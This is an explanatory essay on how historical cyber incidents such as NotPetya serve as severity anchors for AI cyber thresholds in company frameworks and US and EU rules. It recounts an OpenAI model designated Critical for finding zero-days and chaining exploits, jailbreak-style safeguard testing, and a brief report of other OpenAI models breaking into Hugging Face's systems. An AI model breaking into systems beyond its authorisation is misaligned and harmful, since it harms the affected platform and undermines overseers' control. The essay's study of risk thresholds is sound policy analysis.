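# Historical cyber incidents as measures of catastrophic harm in AI cyber thresholds

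## What a severity anchor is and why AI cyber thresholds need one

General-purpose AI models can now find security flaws in real software and write code that exploits them. The companies that build the most capable models publish frontier AI frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a test finds one. These policies usually cover cyberattacks, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI systems that act on their own. They address only harm that the developer considers severe or catastrophic, so the developer needs some idea of how much harm that is.

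A severity anchor is a past incident that people use as a reference point for how much harm counts as catastrophic. The usual anchors for cyberattacks are NotPetya, WannaCry, Colonial Pipeline, Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. An anchor differs from a severity level, which is the stated amount of harm, in deaths, money or disruption, at which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic under a framework or law. Without an anchor, it is hard to tell whether a severity level of, for example, $1 billion is high or low.

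### Five incidents and the terms they require

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens the security of software or hardware. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no patch yet, typically because the software's maker does not know about it. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further human action. Its payload is the part that does the intended damage. Ransomware encrypts the victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. A wiper destroys data with no real means of recovery. Industrial control systems are computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps or centrifuges, so an attacker who reaches them can cause physical damage as well as destroy files.

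North Korean hackers released the ransomware worm WannaCry in May 2017, and it spread across the internet until a researcher found a kill switch in it. The following month, Russian hackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It displayed a ransom note but worked as a wiper, and it reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company that paid the hackers. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine by attacking the companies that run the power grid.

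People measure the harm from such incidents in money, disruption or deaths. Money covers lost revenue, repairs and insurers' costs. Disruption covers the services people go without. In a July 2026 report on the *Threat Modeling* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Matthew van der Merwe takes a catastrophic attack on the US grid to mean a blackout lasting roughly a week for about 100 million people. Governments tend to combine the measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cites two government definitions in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths. The definition from FEMA, the US emergency agency, lists casualties, damage and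 disruption but gives no numbers.

The choice of measure can change which incident looks worst. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) counts only economic damage, because it is easier to quantify and depends less on classified information. Halstead and Righetti judge Stuxnet's economic damage relatively limited, but say its geopolitical effects may have been important.

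### Kinds of threshold

Frontier AI frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first and the research organisation METR published a primer on them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to say at what point they would regard a severe risk as intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum describes the resulting policies as having an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches a threshold, then the developer examines it more closely, adds safeguards, or holds it back.

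The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of threshold. One is the compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the training records can check it, but more computation does not always mean more danger, so this kind of threshold works best as a first filter.

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do to trigger extra safeguards. Developers use this kind of threshold most. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, for instance, applies to a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The definition does not include an amount of harm.

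A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator accepts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the form it might take for cybercrime: the likelihood that criminals use a model to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set specific numbers. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

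Outcome-based thresholds start from a set of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios in which someone misuses a model to produce them. Assessors then ask whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. Meta's framework takes this approach. One of its cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams carried out at scale, but it gives no figure for "widespread".

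The boundaries between these kinds are not firm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies to a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls it outcome-oriented and points out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering DeepMind's threshold. "Outcome-oriented" seems the better label, since applying DeepMind's wording requires deciding what "severe scale" means.

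Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. If risk thresholds are stated in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, a developer can treat cyber and biological risks equally strictly. A developer that chooses capability thresholds without them may accept much more risk in one field than in another. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

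The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. There is little data from past incidents, the events of most concern are rare, and a company facing a hard limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Agreeing on the limit is difficult even where the data are good. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year across industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

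Companies have adopted only part of this. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. A later review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found no quantitative probabilities in OpenAI's framework. In practice, then, thresholds depend mostly on severity.

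### From an unacceptable outcome to a capability threshold

The reasoning that connects a past attack to a test of an AI model has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome too bad to accept.
2. Work out how an attacker would bring it about: who attacks, which flaws they use, and in what order they proceed.
3. Find the step where a model would help most, usually the one that now stops most attackers.
4. Set the capability threshold at the point where a model gives that help.

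The severity anchor supplies the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum says this kind of analysis, known as threat modelling, typically begins with the most severe potential outcomes, and suggests finding them by studying precedents such as NotPetya or the Morris Worm, an early internet worm. Analysts can also start from what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. This is a useful check because a new kind of attack has no past incident to use as an anchor.

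A little arithmetic shows how far the choice of anchor carries. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm from each success. The harm attributable to AI is this product with the model available minus the same product without it. In their central calculations a model increases the number of attempts and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but $h$ stays fixed. Whatever figure the analyst puts in for $h$ therefore passes straight through to the answer. If an attack has a 20 percent chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion; if the right figure for such an attack is $1 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, and a model that looked intolerable may look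 acceptable.

A severity anchor specifies the size of a harmful outcome, but not how likely that outcome is or how much uplift is too much. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. Developers describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that applying these words requires judgment. An anchor makes that judgment more specific, because developers can ask how much more likely a loss of that size becomes once the model is available.

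### An example: from NotPetya to exploit development

Halstead and Righetti carry out most of this reasoning for worms that destroy or encrypt data. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is a loss the size of NotPetya's, which they put at roughly $10 billion. To cause it, an attacker needs an exploit that gives access to many machines, code that spreads from one machine to the next, and a payload.

The exploit appears to be by far the hardest part. NotPetya used two exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. According to press reports, the agency's analysts spent nearly a year on one of them, EternalBlue, which WannaCry also used. Comparable wiper or ransomware payloads now sell for about $1,000. In the historical data Halstead and Righetti use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009, and both came within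 about ten weeks of the leak.

So the threshold should be set on exploit development, and it has to specify which exploits count. Halstead and Righetti define "elite exploits" as those that need no action by the victim, let the attacker run any code remotely with administrator privileges or higher, and work against more than 10 million systems. They would consider it a sign of danger if tests showed that a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers, with access to the model, can develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. A developer can test for that ability before any worm exists.

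The incident makes it plausible, but not certain, that exploits are the bottleneck. Anyone could use EternalBlue after the leak, yet states built the two destructive worms, which suggests that the remaining work also takes considerable skill. A model that helped only with exploits might leave many attackers unable to do the rest. The incident also doesn't match companies' thresholds well. Nearly all of them treat the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, but Microsoft had patched the flaws behind EternalBlue in March 2017, before either attack. The worms succeeded because the exploit was powerful and many organisations had not installed the patch.

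A different anchor would lead to a different threshold. Halstead and Righetti think that attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities than data-destroying worms do, so a developer who started from Stuxnet could not rely on a single test of exploit writing. Their analysis does not cover which outcome to choose as the anchor. They write that a threat model can estimate how risky a capability is but cannot determine whether that risk is unacceptable, and they leave the acceptable level to future work.

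### Why a safety case depends on the anchor

The same gap appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint effort of GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The main claim is that there is no unacceptable cyber risk. It is broken down into specific risk models, such as an AI model helping a technically trained person with little knowledge of security to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers assess these risks by scoring the model on hacking tasks that serve as proxies for real attacks. Uplift is defined precisely, as raising an attacker to the effectiveness of the next tier, here an "apprentice" with one to three years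 of professional experience, but unacceptable risk is not. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than the methods allow. They acknowledge that this leaves significant room for interpretation, and they assume that someone else has already determined what risk is acceptable. If tests showed that a model turns novices into apprentices, a developer who takes NotPetya as the measure of severe harm might still defend the claim that the model cannot help cause such harm, because state hackers, not apprentices, built that worm. A developer who counts a ransomware attack on a single hospital as severe would find the claim much harder to defend, even with the same model and the same scores.

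## The levels of harm set in company frameworks and laws

Published severity levels for AI-enabled harm run from 50 deaths or $1 billion to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. California set the lower level in SB 53, a 2025 law, and New York adopted it in an amendment to its RAISE Act. The higher level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with such laws, uses nearly the same figures as California.

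Most other companies give no figure. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of the cyber thresholds its members were using in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe abilities or outcomes without numbers. xAI does set a number in its Risk Management Framework. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, but covers them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the EU AI Act, defines cyber offence without a number. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, would have set the level of harm at $500 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

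| Document | Date and status | Level of harm relevant to cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion, from "a single incident" |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion |
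| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million in damage from one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; current | No figure: "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025; current, with a rewrite promised in August 2026 | "Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", or "death or grave injury of thousands of people" |
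| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026; current | "Greater than 50 fatalities", or "$1 billion of property damages or losses", from one incident |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 version | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 2025 | No figure: "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
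| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | In use January 2026 | No figure: "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations", and two kinds of break-in |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | In use January 2026 | No figure: "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure" |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | In use January 2026 | No amount of harm: finding and exploiting "new, high-value vulnerabilities" |
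| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0, February 2026; version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.0 has no cyber threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Covers cyber offence, to comply with SB 53 |

### What California's law counts

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The severity level therefore determines what a company must plan for and disclose, but does not make the company liable for the harm.

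A risk is catastrophic under the act if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
2. The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to one of several crimes, such as extortion or theft.

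The condition about human oversight narrows the cyber provision, because grammatically it applies to the cyberattack as well as to the listed crimes. If a criminal asks a model to write an exploit and then carries out the attack, a human is directing it, and the incident falls outside this part of the definition however much damage it does. The weapons provision has no such condition, so it covers a model that only advises a human. People planned and launched all five incidents usually used as severity anchors. A repeat of any of them with AI assistance would probably not count under the cyber provision, even if it killed hundreds of people.

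The act doesn't say how much human involvement is "meaningful". Someone who names a target and leaves the model to plan and run the whole operation has arguably not supervised the model, and a court could well treat that as an attack without meaningful oversight. As models become able to do more of the work alone, more attacks will fit the definition.

It is also unclear which losses count toward the money figure. The act defines property as tangible or intangible property, which should include computers ruined by a wiper and, most likely, destroyed data and stolen money. Lost revenue is doubtful, because when an attack stops a factory for a week, the owner's lost sales are not obviously property that someone damaged or took. California's courts draw a similar line in negligence law. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak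 near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage.

That case doesn't settle how a court would read SB 53. A lawyer could argue that the factory's owner lost the use of its property, or that its contracts are intangible property, but the more natural reading leaves out most lost revenue. Published estimates of what past attacks cost usually include losses from interrupted business, so an incident with an estimated cost of $1.5 billion might not reach the level in the statute.

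How the single-incident rule applies is also open to dispute, because the act does not define an incident. A worm that spreads from one release to thousands of companies looks like one incident, while a year of separate ransomware attacks looks like many, even if the same gang carried them all out with help from the same model.

The act also excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A model that only repeats a published exploit would therefore add nothing to catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the exploit were as powerful as EternalBlue, the leaked exploit used by the 2017 worms.

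### The vetoed bill, New York and the EU

SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Its cyber provision covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack, so it would have applied when a human attacker followed a model's instructions. It counted harm from a series of attacks as well as from a single one, and it did not limit damage to property. Its threshold of $500 million was half that of SB 53. But the provision applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure, and the bill did not put a number on "mass casualties". A separate provision, also with a $500 million threshold, covered crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight.

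SB 1047 would also have had heavier consequences than SB 53. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", the bill's term for harm at this level. SB 53 requires disclosure but lets the company decide whether to release the model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". Lost money fits that wording better than it fits California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. Anterola and colleagues give the current threshold as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, the same as California's. New York lowered the casualty threshold but kept the monetary one, which suggests that the state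 aimed to match California rather than reassess how much harm is catastrophic.

The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyber offence, which it describes as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. Each company then defines its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what models can do. The Code covers help to human attackers, which SB 53's cyber provision leaves out, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular past attack was large enough to count.

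The EU AI Act can require a report for an event that falls far below every level in the table. Its definition of a serious incident covers either the death of one person or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### OpenAI's two definitions

The levels of financial loss in OpenAI's two documents differ by a factor of a hundred or more. "Hundreds of billions" literally means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's figure of $1 billion. The gap in deaths is about fortyfold if "thousands" means at least 2,000. NotPetya's losses, usually estimated at $10 billion, are ten times the lower level and a twentieth of the higher one.

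OpenAI attributes the difference to the frameworks' purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework shows how the company meets its legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices, so OpenAI writes that it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". According to the Preparedness Framework, its bar is high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI adds that its safety measures also address many harms below that bar.

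When it published the newer document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. This is a fair description of the safeguards. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, the framework commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and SB 53 does not require this. However, the law sets a much lower level of harm than the framework does. An attack that costs $20 billion would far exceed California's level but still be far below OpenAI's.

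The two documents also differ in the losses they cover. "Economic damage" in the Preparedness Framework clearly includes lost revenue. "Property damages or losses" in the Frontier Governance Framework might include it, since "losses" can be read separately from "property", while the statute's wording ties the loss to property. OpenAI's figure of 50 refers to fatalities, while California also counts serious injuries. But OpenAI's definition says that systemic risk "includes" such harm, so the figures are not a strict minimum. OpenAI also assesses help to human attackers, in wording close to the EU Code's.

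Despite such different severity levels, the capability thresholds are nearly the same. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, and Tier 2 repeats the High threshold but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. A developer who strictly derived capability thresholds from outcomes would have to explain why a $1 billion loss and a $200 billion loss call for the same test.

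One possible explanation is that the same exploit might cause either loss, depending on how many machines have the flaw and how quickly defenders react, and a developer cannot learn either of those by testing a model. If so, a threshold set for the larger loss would also be reasonable for the smaller one. But it is at least as likely that OpenAI kept its existing thresholds and put the legal definition above them. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies in general have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

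The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but it requires severe harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which seems to favour sudden events over slow accumulation. Yet the danger it associates with the High cyber level is an increase in the volume of existing attacks. This tension is sharper in the Frontier Governance Framework, which mentions harm from a single incident in its definition but gives the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks" as an example of Tier 2.

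### Thresholds without an amount of harm

Among the companies that give no figure, Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a severity level. Because its threshold concerns expected harm, a model could reach it by making one enormous attack more likely or by adding many ordinary ones. DeepMind also compares the harm with what would occur in a world without generative AI, as Anterola and colleagues note, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison. But DeepMind doesn't put a value on "severe scale", so outsiders can't tell whether an extra $5 billion a year in harm would reach it.

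Microsoft's framework has four risk levels, from Low to Critical. A model is rated High if it gives meaningful uplift to attackers of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. This definition includes disruption as a kind of harm but sets no minimum severity, so a six-hour blackout and a six-week blackout could both qualify.

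Two of the three outcomes that Meta uses as thresholds describe break-ins rather than damage. One is an automated compromise of a corporate network that is fully patched and otherwise well defended, which would count even if the intruder then did nothing. The other is automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. Only Meta's third threshold, on fraud and scams, mentions economic damage. Amazon's threshold, which mentions no harm, applies when a model lets someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation.

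In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic mentioned models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The Forum's list still contains this wording. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the threshold or safeguards, and kept testing models' cyber abilities without a commitment in the policy to add safeguards at a given point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. California's level applies to Anthropic regardless of its voluntary policy, so its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence.

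xAI's figures resemble the statutory ones, with twice as many deaths. Its definition depends more on the attacker's motive, however. A ransomware gang that shut down hospitals for money could cause the stated number of deaths, but it is not clear that this would be cyberterrorism.

For most of these thresholds, the attacker's skill matters more than the amount of harm. The Frontier Model Forum observes that frameworks concentrate on attackers with little expertise and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it includes help to expert attackers. The focus on novices fits poorly with the past incidents usually used as anchors, since governments were behind all of them except Colonial Pipeline. A company that bases its definition of severe harm on a government's attack but assumes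 the attacker is a novice has to show that the novice, with the model's help, could cause harm on the same scale.

### Which documents name a past incident

None of the severity levels or cyber thresholds in the table refers to a past cyberattack. The laws and xAI give numbers, OpenAI gives broad ranges in one document and numbers in the other, and the remaining companies use words such as "severe", "widespread" and "destructive".

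The Forum names NotPetya and the Morris Worm only as an aid to building scenarios, and specifies no amount of harm for either. It suggests that companies can also look for worst cases by consulting experts, conducting surveys or holding workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. It says they should then write detailed scenarios that include the attacker, the flaws exploited and the estimated impact.

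The Forum's two examples, the Morris Worm and NotPetya, differ greatly in cost. A graduate student released the Morris Worm in 1988. According to the FBI, it hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, and estimates of the damage ran from $100,000 into the millions. Even $10 million would be one percent of California's level and about a thousandth of the usual estimate for NotPetya. But the Morris Worm was one of the worst attacks ever by the share of the internet it affected. Pairing the two makes sense if the purpose is to collect ways an attack can spread, but it would not help a company decide how much damage is catastrophic.

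OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology contains a reference point. It applies to a model that can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a class that includes smallpox and anthrax. OpenAI writes that such a threat could cause millions of deaths. Its Critical threshold for cyber refers only to a possible "catastrophe" from hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure, and does not compare this to any attack or class of attacks.

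OpenAI's framework reserves Critical for capabilities that present a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", while High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing threats. By this definition, a past attack can help show what High means but is not an example of Critical. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it would be new, meaning that the same attacker could not achieve the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021. A government that repeated NotPetya would not meet this test, because a government carried out that attack in 2017 without AI, but a lone hacker who repeated it probably would.

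This limits what a severity anchor can do within OpenAI's framework, but anchors still have some use there. A new method of attack can cause a familiar kind of loss, such as ruined computers or interrupted trade, and past incidents are the only direct evidence of how large those losses become.

### A model designated Critical before any attack

OpenAI first applied its Critical cyber level in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It paused some training for two weeks, partly for this reason and partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

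Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws, both minor and serious, in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed Astra with benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers. While working on these, Astra discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit.

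In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a web file would run commands on the computer running the browser. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

These abilities are remarkable, but the announcement doesn't estimate how many deaths or how much economic damage they could lead to. Astra had not caused either, and OpenAI says that it was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The announcement's examples also don't include the type of exploit that Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to a destructive worm, one that works remotely and needs no action from the victim. The browser exploit begins when the browser opens a file, and the operating system attack requires an account on the machine.

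A capability threshold is supposed to take effect before anyone is hurt, and a model that can do what Astra did may well be able to write other kinds of exploit, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI acted too early. The amount of harm matters at the next step, when the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model later in September. In its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems also monitor users and block requests.

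Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the company is trying to prevent. If severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, a developer could accept a fairly high chance that someone uses the model in a $5 billion attack and still satisfy the Preparedness Framework. The same chance would be much harder to accept under the Frontier Governance Framework, which sets the level at $1 billion. OpenAI's announcement refers only to the Preparedness Framework.

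On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise that framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safe training. It does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, and its stated aims for the revision concern safeguards, not the amount of harm. The April 2025 definition of severe harm therefore still applies.

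## NotPetya and the ten-billion-dollar estimate

NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, and most accounts put its cost at $10 billion. That number comes from a White House official, and nobody has published the calculation behind it. An economic study arrives at a similar total, though one step in it is weak, and rougher estimates range from $2.6 billion to $17 billion. The attack almost certainly cost more than $1 billion, but it is much harder to tell whether it cost $3 billion or $15 billion.

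### What happened in June 2017

Businesses in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. Its maker, Linkos Group, is a small family-run company in Kyiv. By mid-April 2017 hackers had broken into Linkos's update system, and they used the updates to install a backdoor in its customers' networks. On 27 June they delivered NotPetya by this route. One customer was Merck, an American drug company. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, quotes Merck's internal investigation in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically, so the company received the tampered updates without anyone opening a suspicious file.

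Inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used the leaked EternalBlue exploit against computers that lacked Microsoft's patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. It then encrypted each computer's data and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers had no system for keeping track of the decryption codes, according to *Pirates without Borders*, a 2020 study by Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva.

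The worm infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. The final count was over 40,000.

Ukraine had by far the most infections. Andy Greenberg, a WIRED journalist who wrote a book about the hackers, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the worm hit around 90 percent of the computers at Oschadbank, a large Ukrainian bank. An IT administrator at the health ministry found the metro's contactless payment system down on his way home, and he tried one dead cash machine after another to get money for a token. A Ukrainian official said that about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair.

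NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil producer Rosneft. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. Merck could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospitals lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

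A company's losses depended partly on how it had built its network. A case study from Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) uses Maersk to show the value of dividing a network into segments and planning for data recovery. The advertising group WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, lost only about $15 million.

On 15 February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya.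 It puts the losses of just three victims (Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large drug company) at nearly $1 billion.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

In August 2018, Greenberg reported in WIRED a White House assessment of more than $10 billion in total damage. Tom Bossert, who was President Trump's homeland security adviser and the administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, had confirmed the figure to him. Halstead and Righetti traced the estimate back to Bossert but found no public calculations for it.

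Bossert may well have seen information that outsiders lack, such as intelligence reports or private briefings from companies. But without the calculation, nobody can check whether the total includes Ukraine, lost sales, or the losses of companies that depended on the victims. The White House's public statement in February 2018 was vaguer, referring to "billions of dollars in damage" (RFE/RL, *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'*, 2018). At about the same time, the Washington Free Beacon reported an estimated cost to companies of more than $1.2 billion, roughly an eighth of the later $10 billion figure.

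Most of the $10 billion, then, has to come from victims who did not publish their losses or from companies that the worm never infected. Direct loss is the loss to infected organisations, and indirect loss is the loss to their uninfected suppliers and customers. Company announcements give a reasonable idea of direct loss, at least for large firms outside Ukraine, but indirect loss has to be estimated.

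### Direct losses at eight companies

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for victims of NotPetya, and kept eight firms. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, and organisations that are not publicly traded, such as government agencies and hospitals. They also left out a few known victims, including the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, because they lacked data on these companies' customers and suppliers.

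| Company | Reported cost | What the reported cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (drugs) | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs in 2017 |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | Lost revenue at its subsidiary TNT Express, and restoring systems |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, restoring systems and other extraordinary costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repair, plus lost sales |
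| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Losses after production, shipping and invoicing stopped at some sites |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million for repair |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Apparently sales that moved from the second quarter to the third |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Cost before insurance |

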